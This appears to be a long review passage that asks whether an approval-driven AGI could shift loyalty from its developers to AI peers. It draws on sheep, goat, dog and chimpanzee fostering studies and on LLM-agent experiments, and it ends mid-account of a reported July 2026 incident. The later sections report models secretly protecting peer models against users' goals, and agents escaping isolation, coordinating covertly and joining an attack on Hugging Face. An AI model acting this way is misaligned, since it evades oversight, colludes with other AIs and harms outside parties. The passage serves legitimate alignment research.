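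When the animals were mature, the researchers let them choose daily between tethered sheep and goats of both sexes. Fostered males almost always preferred to socialise and mate with their foster mother's species, while fostered females chose the two species about equally often. Having a sibling of their own species did not weaken the effect, and having a sibling of the foster species did not strengthen it. The normally raised animals chose only their own species, although they too had lived with both since birth.

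The animals' preferences therefore depended on the species of the mother that raised them. Contact with the other species was not enough to make an animal prefer it, and daily contact with their own kind did not stop the fostered males from preferring the other. Frequency of contact may still have played a part, because a suckling lamb spends a lot of time beside its mother, but the siblings' lack of influence suggests that her role as mother mattered more than the time spent with her.

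The team then moved the animals into flocks of their own species and tested them again each year. *Sex differences in the influence of mothers on the sociosexual preferences* (2001) reports the results after three years, though Kendrick said four years in his lecture. The males' preferences had hardly changed. Within one or two years, the females preferred mates of their own species, but they kept some social interest in the species that had raised them.

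Nobody knows why the sexes differed. Kendrick suspects testosterone before birth makes the male brain more susceptible to the mother's influence. Castrating males within two days of birth only slightly reduced their preference for her species, which suggests later testosterone matters little. He also told Discover that females form more kinds of bonds, with mates, other females and their young, and so may depend less on early experience. If that guess is right, an AGI that formed many working relationships might also depend less on its early experience.

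### Lambs and kids raised in pairs

An older experiment had a very different outcome. Price and Tomlinson (1979), in *Species affinities in domestic sheep and goats*, took 27 male lambs and 27 male kids from their mothers at birth, before they had suckled. They housed 15 lambs with 15 kids, one of each per pen, and the rest in same-species pairs. The pairs could not see other animals and drank milk from rubber nipples attached to the pen.

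At about eight months, each animal went alone into a field with six male goats at one end and six rams at the other. Lambs raised with a kid behaved like goats, and kids raised with a lamb behaved like sheep. Price and Tomlinson then kept all the animals together for five weeks before putting the sheep and goats in separate pastures. When they repeated the test after 34 to 90 days of separation, the preferences had reversed. The reversal was more complete in kids that had spent longer with their own species, and they concluded that 60 to 90 days was roughly enough.

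Males' early preference outlasted three years with their own kind in Kendrick's experiment but disappeared within about three months in Price and Tomlinson's. The obvious explanation is that Kendrick's males had bonded with a mother, while Price and Tomlinson's had only had a companion of their own age. If so, it matters for an AGI whether its developers were more like a foster mother, who provides nearly everything, or like one early acquaintance. But the experiments also differed in other ways. Kendrick tested mainly for interest in females, while Price and Tomlinson measured time beside herds of males. Kendrick's animals had also known their own species from birth, whereas Price and Tomlinson's had never met theirs and might have been interested because it was new.

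Price and Tomlinson noticed that when a young animal arrived in the field, the goats called to it, paced and reared up against the fence, while the rams mostly ignored it. Three of the 11 lambs raised with other lambs clearly preferred the goats, though they had never met a goat before. With so few animals this could be chance, and the goats' sexual activity may have been part of the attraction. Still, a lively response may be able to draw an animal away from its own kind without any shared history, and AI peers would respond to the AGI at once and at length.

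The familiar companion also strongly affected an animal's behavior while it was present. The researchers released nine pairs into the field together, and in seven of them the two animals had preferred opposite herds. The partners stayed close and almost always went to the same herd, but they spent only 41% of their time near either herd, compared with about 90% when they were alone. An animal's preference when tested alone therefore poorly predicted what it would do with its companion.

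### Puppies and the timing of contact

In birds such as geese, an early attachment forms during a short sensitive period, when experience has an unusually large and lasting effect. Freedman, King and Elliot looked for a similar period in dogs (*Critical period in the social development of dogs*, 1961). They put eight litters, with their mothers, in fenced one-acre fields where the puppies met no people. According to CattleDog Publishing's *Puppy Behavior*, the researchers took 29 puppies indoors for one week each, at 2, 3, 5, 7 or 9 weeks of age, then returned them to the field, and left five more in the field throughout.

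During the week indoors, a person played with each puppy and looked after it in three half-hour sessions a day. Three-week-olds climbed on the experimenter and chewed his clothes. Five-week-olds were wary at first but playing by the end of the first session. Seven-week-olds needed about two days to lose their fear, and nine-week-olds about three.

At 14 weeks, all the puppies left the field for two weeks of tests and daily handling. By the end, only the five that had never been indoors were still significantly harder to handle. The researchers petted one of these five every day for another three months, but *Why you need to socialize your puppy* (2016) reports that it barely became more sociable. The article also warns that petting a frightened dog against its will can make it more afraid, so a gentler method might have worked better.

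Timing mattered more than quantity. A week of sessions totaled 10.5 hours, about half of one percent of the 12 weeks the puppies spent isolated from people. That was enough to make people acceptable company, while three months of daily petting later on did little for the one puppy that received it. But the early sessions added human company without replacing that of other dogs, since the puppies still had their mothers and littermates all day. No test measured whether they preferred people to dogs.

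The period seems to close because puppies become afraid of what is unfamiliar. An AGI would have no such period unless programmers gave it a similar fear or made it less able to learn about new company as it aged. Such a period would not by itself favour the developers, because if a few hours at the right time are enough, a few hours among AI peers at that time might also make the AGI value their approval for life.

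Dogs also show that an animal's innate preferences need not favour its own species. *Alleviation of separation distress in 3 breeds of young dogs* (1977) tested whether food, toys, another dog or a person could calm the cries of 24 puppies separated from their familiar company. The person worked best, followed by the other dog. Thousands of years of domestication have presumably made puppies receptive to people. Programmers could attempt something comparable much faster by tuning an AGI's innate detectors to respond only to humans.

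### Chimpanzees raised by people

Many former pet and performing chimpanzees have gone through a change close to the one an AGI might undergo. They spend their first years largely among humans. When they become too strong to handle, their owners give them up to zoos and sanctuaries, where they live with other chimpanzees. *The impact of atypical early histories on pet or performer chimpanzees* (Freeman and Ross, 2014) draws on 1,385 hours of observation of 60 chimpanzees at nine zoos and sanctuaries. Thirty-six of the chimpanzees had been pets or performers.

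Freeman and Ross used old records to calculate the share of its first four years that each animal had spent with chimpanzees, from 0 (only humans) to 1 (only chimpanzees). They compared three groups because the scores clustered together. The table gives the average percentage of observed time each group spent grooming. The published group sizes add up to 59.

| Early company | Chimpanzees | Grooming others | Being groomed |
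|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly human | 6 | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| Mixed | 32 | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| Mostly chimpanzee | 21 | 8.6% | 6.5% |

Grooming is one of the main ways chimpanzees maintain relationships. The animals were 21 years old on average and had lived at their current home for about nine and a half years, so their early company seems to have affected their behaviour long after it changed. Those from mostly human homes also showed no sexual behaviour with others during the observations. The groups did not differ significantly in play or aggression.

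These animals may never have learned how to groom. *Early life experience and alterations of group composition shape the social grooming*, a separate study of former pets and entertainers, suggests this explanation, since people don't usually groom chimpanzees and an infant living among people gets little practice. The animals also weren't choosing between chimpanzees and people, so their lack of grooming doesn't show that they preferred people. An AGI that spent its early training with developers might be awkward among AIs in the same way, without being any more loyal to the developers.

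The comparison has other weaknesses. Only six chimpanzees had mostly human company, and animals with similar histories tended to live at the same institutions, so some of the difference may come from where they live now. *The Lasting Impact of Social Isolation* also notes that early life with humans could include harsh training for performances, sometimes with whips or sticks. Individuals varied widely, and some that had spent little time with other chimpanzees when young groomed normally.

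Chimpanzees that spent infancy mostly with other chimpanzees ate faeces more often than the rest, about 0.6% of the time. Freeman and Ross think that chimpanzees learn this from one another, although zookeepers usually treat it as a sign of distress. If Freeman and Ross are right, these chimpanzees learned useful habits from their early companions and also this useless one, which resembles a norm more than a skill.

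The early company of both parties may matter as well. In *Assessing the sociability of former pet and entertainment chimpanzees*, friendly behaviour was most common when both animals had spent most of their infancy with other chimpanzees. An AGI that had learned its social habits from people might get on less easily, at least at first, with AIs that had learned theirs from one another.

### From company to approval

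The animal experiments mostly measure whose company an animal seeks, and an animal can seek company without getting any approval. In *Attachment behavior of adult dogs living in rescue centers*, Gacsi, Topal and colleagues cite experiments in which puppies stayed attracted to people who had only ever disciplined them strictly. Punishment also didn't stop puppies from approaching a handler. This is what one would expect if Byrnes is right that the desire for company is a separate drive from the desire for approval. A ram's lifelong preference for goats therefore doesn't show that he wants their approval.

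Fostering changed the animals' behavior less than their preferences. Kendrick's fostered lambs played and groomed themselves more than lambs usually do, as goats would, and the fostered goat kids did so less than other kids. But both kept the calls, climbing and feeding habits of their own species. Adopting a foster mother's way of playing is perhaps the closest these animals come to adopting her norms, though they may only be matching how their companions play.

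Harris's evidence from children is about norms, and some of it covers honesty when nobody seems to be watching, which is closer to what developers would need to know. But a child's parents and peers are all human, and the child can expect to join the adults. Former pet chimpanzees are a closer match for an AGI with human developers and AI peers, since they had human carers and now live with other chimpanzees. A keeper could test whether a familiar person's displeasure still stops such a chimpanzee from taking food when that person can't punish it and the other chimpanzees are taking some.

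## Experiments on language-model agents

Language models learn by predicting human text, and companies then train most of them further to give answers that people rate highly. They have no innate approval drive. In the experiments described here, models received no reward for another agent's approval, and their weights did not change. The results can show what groups of AIs are able to do, but not that Approval Reward would cause them to do it.

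Experiments on language-model agents still matter for an AGI. If AIs without an approval drive form their own norms or discount human opinion, developers could not prevent this merely by leaving the drive out. But the results may also have explanations that aren't social. Agents may behave alike because they learned from the same data. They may act out a part the prompt suggests, respond to an accident of its wording, or treat other agents' agreement as evidence about the right answer.

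### Shared conventions

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had copies of a language model play a naming game in populations of 24. On each turn, a program paired two agents at random, and each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt contained its last five turns and an instruction to maximise its own score. The prompt did not mention a wider population, and points depended only on agreement within the pair.

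Populations of all four models tested settled on a single letter. Three of the models did so within about 15 rounds, while Llama 2, the least advanced, took longer. Populations of 200 agents also agreed on one letter, as did populations choosing among 26 letters. The agents mostly followed a simple rule. In a version with two letters, Llama 3.1 agents almost always kept a letter that had matched on their first turn, and they switched after a mismatch 97.3% of the time.

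The populations also developed preferences that single agents lacked. With no memory of earlier turns, Llama 3.1 agents picked M over Q 50.8% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, so a developer who tested a single agent before its first turn would have found no bias. By their third turn, agents picked M 56.3% of the time, because they did not treat the two letters alike. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 84.8% of the time, while an agent with the letters swapped in its history chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Small differences like this grew as the agents interacted, until whole populations favoured one letter.

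Ashery and colleagues then took populations that had already settled on one letter and added agents that always used the other. In experiments with people, such a minority can overturn a convention once it makes up about 25% of the group. Among the models, the share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter its populations favoured. At 2%, one added agent was enough to change the convention in a population of 48. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the letter they disfavoured even without any added agents.

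These results can be explained without a social motive. Agents earned points for matching their partner's choice, which was easiest to guess from what earlier partners had chosen. A mathematical model of agents that only remember words converges similarly. The agents were very unlikely to be acting out loyalty to a group, because the prompt never mentioned one, and the results held up when the researchers varied the prompt. Shared training probably played a larger part. Each population consisted of copies of one model, so its members shared the same quirks, and the favoured letters differed between models.

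Approval could play the same role in a population of AGIs as points did in the game. If each agent tried to please whichever agent it was working with, the population could arrive at a norm that nobody had aimed for. A quirk that all the agents shared would act like the steady pull in the averaging model. A few agents that never gave up the developers' norm might be enough to restore it if the population already leaned toward it, but would have little effect if the population leaned the other way. Restoring the norm would probably be harder than in the game, where no letter has an advantage over another, because skipping human review saves time.

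### Conformity to wrong answers

Agreeing with others was the right thing to do in the naming game, but conformity experiments test what a model does when the others are wrong. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) introduced BenchForm, a benchmark for this. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) also asked whether a model's conformity depends on who the others are, which is closer to the AGI's situation.

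In one experiment, 12 models did nine kinds of task, from comparing line lengths to solving logic puzzles. Each model saw seven supposed participants give the same wrong answer. With no information about the participants, the models abandoned their own answer for the wrong one 13.3% of the time. This rose to 17.4% when the prompt told a model that it was an AI assistant and labelled the seven as AI assistants too. When the label was "human participant", the rate was 11.8%, which was not significantly different from 13.3%.

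Assigning the model to an arbitrary group had a larger effect. When the prompt put it in Group Blue, it followed a wrong majority from Group Blue 16.4% of the time and one from Group Green 4.2% of the time. Swapping the colours made almost no difference. In the human experiment on which Soffer and colleagues modelled theirs, people followed a wrong majority 32% of the time when there were no groups, 58% when it came from their own group and 8% when it came from the other. The models also followed their own group more often than the other, but by a much smaller margin than people did.

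Seven matching answers are evidence, so a model that is unsure of its own answer may be right to switch to that answer. That can't explain the difference between Blue and Green, because a colour carries no information about accuracy. The prompt might explain it, because announcing two groups and labelling every answer suggests that the groups are supposed to matter, as they do in many stories people have written. A model that continued such a story would behave as these models did without caring about either group.

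Most of the effect disappeared when Soffer and colleagues asked the models to think step by step before answering. Conformity to an unlabelled majority fell from 13.3% to 6.7%. Averaged over the different kinds of group, conformity no longer differed significantly from this lower figure, whether the majority came from the models' own group or the other one. The bias therefore looks more like a result of answering hastily than a goal. An AGI with Approval Reward might not lose its bias so easily, because people who want to be liked still want it when they think harder, and may just find better ways to achieve it.

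Soffer and colleagues also tested a lone dissenter from another group, which is the position a developer would be in when objecting to a consensus of AIs. In the classic experiments on people, one dissenter who gives the right answer greatly reduces conformity. Models that answered without reasoning followed their own group's wrong answer more often when the dissenter came from the other group, 21.4% of the time instead of 16.7%. The increase was smallest when the groups were AIs and humans, and it too disappeared when the models reasoned first.

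### Advice from experts, friends and other models

The humans in that study had no particular qualifications, whereas an AGI's developers would presumably know something about its work. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) varied the humans' expertise in *Who Do LLMs Trust?* They asked four models 300 yes-or-no questions each on reading passages, general reasoning and morality. The prompt added that up to nine experts, friends or other language models had all given a particular answer. That answer was right half the time, whichever group had supposedly given it.

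When nine experts gave the wrong answer, the models agreed with them 36.5% of the time on the reading questions and 63.9% of the time on the moral ones. When nine other language models gave the wrong answer, the models agreed 16.0% and 38.7% of the time. The models got 10% to 12% of the reading questions wrong without any advice, so the other models' wrong answers had little effect on those questions. Friends had about as much influence as language models.

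Bajaj and Tiganj also gave models conflicting advice from one human and one language model. The models rarely changed their original answer, but when they did, they moved towards a human expert's answer in 81% to 95% of cases, depending on the kind of question. When the human was a friend, they did so in only 28% to 40% of cases, and otherwise moved towards the language model's answer. These results fit well with those of Soffer and colleagues. An adviser seems to gain a lot of influence from being an expert but little from being human.

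The most natural explanation is that the models treated agreement as information. Experts are usually right, and the models had no way to discover that these experts were right only half the time. Bajaj and Tiganj point out that the models faced no social evaluation, and they attribute the effect to a learned rule of thumb about expertise or a learned habit of deferring to it. The wording probably contributed too, since "domain expert" strongly implies that the source should be believed.

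If an AGI deferred to its developers for this reason, it would do so only as long as it considered them the better judges. AI peers that were right more often would gain the developers' influence, at least on questions of fact. That would be reasonable on many technical matters, but bad when the question is whether the AGI may delete a log, because the developers should have authority over that even if they are worse at predicting the result. Approval Reward might help preserve their authority, because an idol's disapproval can hurt even when the idol is wrong.

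### Text written by models

An AGI could respond to AI peers without being told which they are if it responds to how they write. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI–AI bias* by giving language models descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each item had a description written by a person, such as a seller's advertisement or a paper's own abstract, and five language models wrote others. The same five models then acted as buyers or researchers and chose between two items, one with the human description and one with a model's, without being told who had written either. The team presented every pair in both orders because some models tend to choose whatever comes first.

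The AI-written descriptions could be better, so Laurito and colleagues also asked 13 research assistants to choose, six for each kind of item. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the item with the AI-written description.

| Items | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
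| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The difference is very large for products, much smaller for papers and films, and absent for films described by GPT-3.5. The smaller differences are uncertain because there were so few human judges, but the judges would have to be extremely unusual to account for the difference between 36% and 89%.

The wording of the prompts used to generate descriptions does not seem to explain the result either. In *AI-AI Bias*, an earlier version of the study, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) asked models for product descriptions using two prompts, only one of which told them to make the product attractive. GPT-4 chose its own descriptions over human ones 88% of the time with one prompt and 87% with the other. GPT-3.5's descriptions were chosen a few percentage points less often without that instruction, but most models still preferred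 them to the human ones. The researchers used only one wording when asking models to choose between descriptions, so the effect of that wording remains untested.

A model might recognise its own writing and favour it, which would be a problem for developers whose AGI worked among copies of itself. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data to test this. He compared how often each model chose its own descriptions with the rate expected from how popular those descriptions were with all the models and how much that model liked AI text in general. Models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The analysis would very probably have detected a difference of five points. Żatuchin, who is affiliated with a company as well as a university, concludes that models share a taste for AI prose in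 general.

Familiarity could produce a taste for AI-written text. Żatuchin cites work in which models acting as judges gave higher scores to text they found more predictable, whoever had written it. Models trained on similar data would find one another's prose predictable, which would resemble the familiarity mechanism that Heyes proposes for people. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) accept that the models may simply be reacting to features of AI style. They add that this is still a mistake, because an advertisement's style is poor evidence about the product, and that it harms people just as much.

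In another study that Żatuchin reanalysed, four models answered questions using either a passage found by search or one written by a model, and they relied more on passages they had written themselves. But a model's own passage also agrees with what it has already learned, so this result doesn't separate the effect of similarity from that of agreement. An AGI might likewise follow a copy of itself because the copy agreed with it, even if it didn't care what the copy thought of it.

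Labels can push models the other way, toward text labeled as human-written. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) took 30 passages from a book by Raymond Queneau that retells one incident on a bus in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 write its own versions in the same 30 styles, then asked 556 people and 13 models which text in each pair matched the style better. Without labels, the models chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time. They chose it 29.8% of the time with correct labels and 64.1% of the time with swapped labels. Labeling a text as human rather than AI therefore raised the models' preference for it by 34.3 percentage points, compared with 13.7 points for people.

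Labels that read only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" had a similar effect, so the famous author's name was not the cause. Haverals and Martin think the models absorbed a human prejudice against machine-made art from their training, including the ratings people gave the models' answers. People particularly value human authorship in literature, so the label might have less effect on a bug report.

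An AGI might therefore give a developer's comment more weight because a person signed it, but less because of how it is written. If an AI assistant rewrote the comment before the AGI saw it, the new style would count in its favor, but the AGI might no longer treat it as coming from a person.

### Whether agents treat humans as an out-group

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested for favouritism towards participants, rather than towards items they had made, by having agents divide points between others. Psychologists have used this method since the 1970s to study favouritism between arbitrary groups. The researchers described 64 agents as students at the same school and split them into two groups. An agent then chose one of 13 ways to divide points between two others. In one set of options, the middle choice gave both recipients 12 points, and each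 step away from it moved one point from one recipient to the other.

When the agents divided points between a member of their own group and a member of the other, they gave on average about 15 points to their own side and 9 to the other. They did not show this bias when both recipients belonged to the same group. The bias grew as the experiment went on and the agents wrote reflections on earlier rounds into their memory.

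The researchers then told the agents that everyone in the other group was human. The bias vanished, and on average the agents' choices between an AI and a human split almost evenly. The bias returned when the agents were unsure whether the others were really human.

Wang and colleagues attribute the bias between groups of AIs to a habit absorbed from human writing, and the fair treatment of humans to a norm that the models learned separately. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) independently supports the first explanation. In that study, 77 models completed sentences with openings such as "We are". Nearly all the models trained only to predict text favoured "us" and disparaged "them", as did some that had received further training. A model might also have recognised the set-up from the famous original experiments on arbitrary groups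 and produced the expected result. Casting the agents as students could have encouraged this.

Soffer and colleagues also found that models did not treat humans the way they treated other out-groups. They suggest that this is because training rewards deference to people, though they note that models may already assume unlabelled participants are human. If training is responsible, the developers of an AGI might be able to instil a similar exception for themselves. But the exception would apply only when the AGI knew it was dealing with a person, and an AGI that received its developers' judgements through several layers of AI managers would seldom have clear evidence that it was.

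These agents relied only on their beliefs, whereas an AGI with Byrnes's circuit would also have innate detectors. The agents also lost nothing by giving points away, so a fair division does not show that they would accept a human's disapproval when following other AIs was more rewarding.

### Protecting other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested a situation closer to a real conflict between people's instructions and another AI's interests. All the models tested, including products of several leading companies, sometimes acted to protect another model even though this went against the goals users had given them. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026) that the prompts never mentioned protecting a peer. The models learned about the other model from documents they came across during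 their task.

This rules out an explicit instruction, but documents can suggest a role to play, just as prompts can. If they describe a colleague in danger, the obvious way to continue the story is to protect the colleague. Duke University's *I'm sorry HAL, I can't say that* (2026), a brief commentary, offers two other explanations. The models may have absorbed human ideas about loyalty and survival, or they may have overgeneralized their training to avoid harm and treated deleting a working AI as harm. Neither explanation requires the models to want the other AI's approval.

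The harm-avoidance explanation would apply even to an AGI with no social drives. If it is right, developers would have to teach the AGI explicitly when shutting down an AI is acceptable, and changing whose approval it valued would help little. Loyalty learned from human text is closer to reorientation, since an AGI that read about comradeship might apply the idea to its peers. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could vary whether the other model had ever helped or praised the one under test. If harm avoidance is the cause, the tested model should be just as protective of a model that had done neither.

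### The missing experiment

None of these experiments trained an agent on approval from two groups that disagreed. The labels appeared in a prompt and lasted only as long as the task, and one label usually changed several things at once. "AI assistant" suggests similarity, speed and some competence, while "domain expert" suggests reliability and status. A better experiment would vary number, speed, similarity and stakes separately, and would let approval change what the agent learns. The design below is an original sketch with invented numbers.

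The agent would do tasks that it could complete equally well in two ways. At first, a group of evaluators called the founders would be its only source of approval, and they would approve of one way. Once the agent had learned this, a group of newcomers would arrive who approved of the other. In half of the runs the groups would swap preferences, in case one way happened to be easier. The two groups would be equal in every respect except those that the experimenters changed:

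| Factor | Equal setting | Setting that favours newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 100 evaluations a day from each group | 10,000 a day from newcomers |
| Speed | Both reply after 100 steps | Newcomers reply at once |
| Similarity | Neither group resembles the agent | Newcomers are copies of the agent |
| Stakes | Each controls half its computing time | Newcomers control all of it |

Four factors with two settings each make 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Training ten agents on each would take 160 runs, and every factor could then be judged by comparing the 80 runs at one setting with the 80 at the other. The combinations would also show whether one factor changes the effect of another, for example whether sheer number matters only when the stakes are equal. Counting each of an agent's thousands of choices as separate evidence would be a mistake. When Żatuchin analysed single choices in Laurito's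 data this way, models appeared to have a highly significant preference for their own text, but the effect disappeared once he allowed for differences between pairs of models.

The result would depend heavily on how the experimenters programmed the reward. If every approval counted equally, the agent would reorient to its AI peers simply because they outnumbered its developers, a result that could be predicted from the reward function alone. Faster approval would have an almost equally automatic advantage, because reinforcement learning usually discounts delayed rewards. A reward r that arrives after d steps is worth γᵈr, where γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, approval that takes 100 steps to arrive is worth only 37% as much as immediate approval.

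The experimenters would therefore need a second version of the reward, with something like Byrnes's circuit. A separate predictor would learn how much was at stake with each evaluator, and the reward for that evaluator's approval would be multiplied by the prediction. In a third version, the agent could read every evaluation but would get no reward from it. If the agent followed the newcomers just as closely there, it would be treating their opinions as information, and Approval Reward would not be needed to explain the change.

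To keep human stories out of the results, the experimenters would give the groups neutral names and not tell the agent that one of them stood for its developers. Ideally, the agent would never have read human text. The experimenters could later repeat some runs with a language model, call one group human and the other AI, and then swap the names. Any difference would come from the labels, since nothing else would change.

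After training, the agent would take three tests, one for each meaning of reorientation. In a test of company, it could consult either group but not both. In a test of norms, it would do new kinds of tasks that no one would evaluate. In a test of restraint, it could collect a bonus by doing something that the founders disliked and the newcomers approved of. The founders would see this but could do nothing about it, so their disapproval would be the agent's only reason to refuse. To see whether any change lasted, the experimenters would remove the newcomers and repeat the tests later, as Price and Tomlinson did after separating their sheep and goats.

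The theories predict different results. Byrnes's account predicts that stakes will have the largest effect on restraint, and that number will mainly affect whose company the agent seeks. Harris's theory predicts that similarity will have the largest effect on norms, whether or not approval brings reward. If Heyes is right, number should change the agent's norms even when approval brings no reward, provided the agent also saw the newcomers working in their preferred way. An agent that simply added up discounted rewards would respond to number and speed, and to similarity only if copies of itself were easier to please.

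If all 160 agents trained at once, the founders would have to give a total of 16,000 evaluations a day, so programs would probably have to play the founders in most runs. Real people, with their irregular hours, changing moods and occasional mistakes, could play them in a smaller set of runs. If the agents in those runs turned to the newcomers sooner than the others did, the experimenters could add the same delays and mistakes to the programs one at a time to find out which was responsible.

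## Observations of AI agents interacting at scale

Experimenters control which agents meet and what they can say to one another, but in 2026 researchers could also study large numbers of agents that had met outside experiments. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January, agents seem to have had little influence on one another. In July, about 700 agents at OpenAI joined an attack on another company after meeting on an unauthorised message board. All of these agents ran on language models, and none is known to have had an innate approval drive.

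### Moltbook

Moltbook works like the discussion site Reddit. Agents write posts, comment on them, vote them up or down, and gather in topical communities called submolts. Votes show an agent what others approve of and add up to a score called karma.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) covers roughly the first two weeks, and *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers the first month. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) covers eight months and reports that the agents show many of the statistical regularities of human communities, along with some differences. These regularities are weak evidence that the agents influence one another, because they describe the whole population and could arise even if no agent ever changed.

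| Study | Period | Agents | Posts | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | To 8 February | 38,830 (authors of posts) | 290,251 | 1.84 million |
| Feng and colleagues | 27 January to 28 February | 148,335 | 1.04 million | 3.16 million |
| *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* | First eight months | About 185,000 | Over 4 million | 19 million |

### Whether agents responded to votes and replies

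Li and colleagues found no sign that agents adjusted their posts in response to votes. They divided each agent's posts into blocks (of ten, for example), picked out the highest- and lowest-scoring 30% in each block, and measured whether the next block was closer in meaning to the popular posts than to the unpopular ones. To see what chance would produce, they shuffled the scores within each block and repeated the calculation. The real and shuffled results overlapped almost perfectly, and comparing the posts by wording led to the same conclusion.

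Commenting on a post had no visible effect on an agent's later posts either. They were no more similar to that post than the agent's earlier ones had been. The result was much the same for random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on.

Feng and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion, that agents respond strongly to social rewards. They looked at what each agent did after its most upvoted post. Among the agents with the most karma, about 60% of posts came after that post, compared with about 35% among agents with middling karma. Of 9,214 agents that had described their own persona, 71% wrote posts that matched the description less well after their most upvoted post than before it.

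The two studies could both be right, because they measured different things. Votes might make an agent post more without changing what it posts about. But Approval Reward should draw an agent towards whatever earned approval, and a move away from its persona doesn't show that this happened.

The figures on posting are also hard to interpret without a comparison group. If votes had no effect and an agent's most popular post was equally likely to be any of its *n* posts, then on average (*n* − 1)/(2*n*) of its posts would come after it, which is 33% for an agent with three posts and 45% for one with ten. Popular agents would have a higher share just because they posted more. Chance alone wouldn't take the average share above 50%, but early posts may have attracted more votes for other reasons.

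The change in content has a similar problem, since agents drifted from their personas during their first week anyway. Also, 57% of posts in the data were automated messages for minting a digital token, most of them posted on 9 February. If the analysis included them, an agent that was popular in January and minted tokens in February would look as though popularity had changed it.

The negative result also has a weakness, because the data could hide a real response to votes. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. Many agents would then have had ten posts with nearly equal scores, and sorting these into popular and unpopular would be close to arbitrary. The study by Li and colleagues is still the better evidence of the two because it compared its results with chance.

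Neither result is much evidence about how an AGI with Approval Reward would behave. A vote on Moltbook doesn't update the model's weights, so it can affect an agent only through what the agent reads or records in its notes. Moltbook shows that agents can have a great deal of contact with each other without changing if they have no reason to care about that contact.

### Norms and leaders on Moltbook

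There is some evidence of shared norms. Feng and colleagues used a language model to judge 189 submolts with at least 100 posts each, and it found a clear recurring pattern of posts in 130 of them. Agents also objected to the flood of token messages. In submolts unrelated to cryptocurrency, 305 of the 886 posts discussing the messages complained about them. One agent wrote that "my feed is 90% JSON blobs", referring to the messages' format. Some complaints came from submolts that the flood had not reached.

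The complaints about minting look like norm enforcement by third parties, which both Byrnes and Heyes try to explain, but human forums are full of complaints about spam, and a language model could reproduce them without caring about the norm. The complaints also don't show that any agent stopped minting in response. Some of the recurring patterns were the token messages themselves, and agents with similar instructions would produce others without influencing one another.

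Hostility seemed to spread from posts to comments. On hostile posts, 13.7% of comments were hostile, compared with 3.6% on other posts. A divisive topic could have made both the post and its comments hostile, or the difference could come from a model's tendency to continue in the tone of the text it has just read.

Li and colleagues found no lasting leaders. On any day, fewer than ten agents stood out in the network of comments and replies, and these agents changed from day to day. The researchers also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Thirty received no comments, and only one received recommendations of users or posts that existed, but those recommendations differed from one another. The average content of posts stabilized within days, but individual agents did not move towards that average. *Form Without Function* (2026) likewise reports that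 communities had little topical coherence and that agents rarely argued.

### How much humans directed

The people who set up Moltbook's agents influenced them, and the effects are easy to mistake for social behaviour. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes files in which the owner specifies an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, in more or less detail. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers ran their own agents on the site for a week and scheduled a session every 20 minutes. They instructed each agent to check its notifications and reply to any comments at each one. An observer who saw only the replies might have thought these agents cared about their audience.

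*Form Without Function* separates the effects of instructions from those of the models. Posting volume, comment rates and upvote rates changed overnight when instructions imposed hard limits, but agents largely ignored softer guidance. Their flattering tone and uniform vocabulary persisted regardless of the instructions, so these probably came from the models. Both the changes in activity and the persistent style can be explained without peer influence.

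*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), by Ning Li, uses the timing of posts to distinguish agents running on their own from agents prompted by people. Feng and colleagues cite it as showing that humans started many of the site's viral episodes. But timing is an imperfect guide. The researchers who scheduled sessions every 20 minutes sometimes had to restart them by hand because of technical limits, which would have made autonomous agents look irregular.

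A few accounts produced much of the activity. In Li and colleagues' data, three accounts wrote about a quarter of all comments. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found one account that posted 6,384 times in 15 days, or about once every three and a half minutes. That study did not verify that every account belonged to an AI, and it had no comparable data from a human forum to show which patterns were unique to agents.

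### The July 2026 incident

In early July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, and some had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

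The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the investigation's scope and could redact non-public information.

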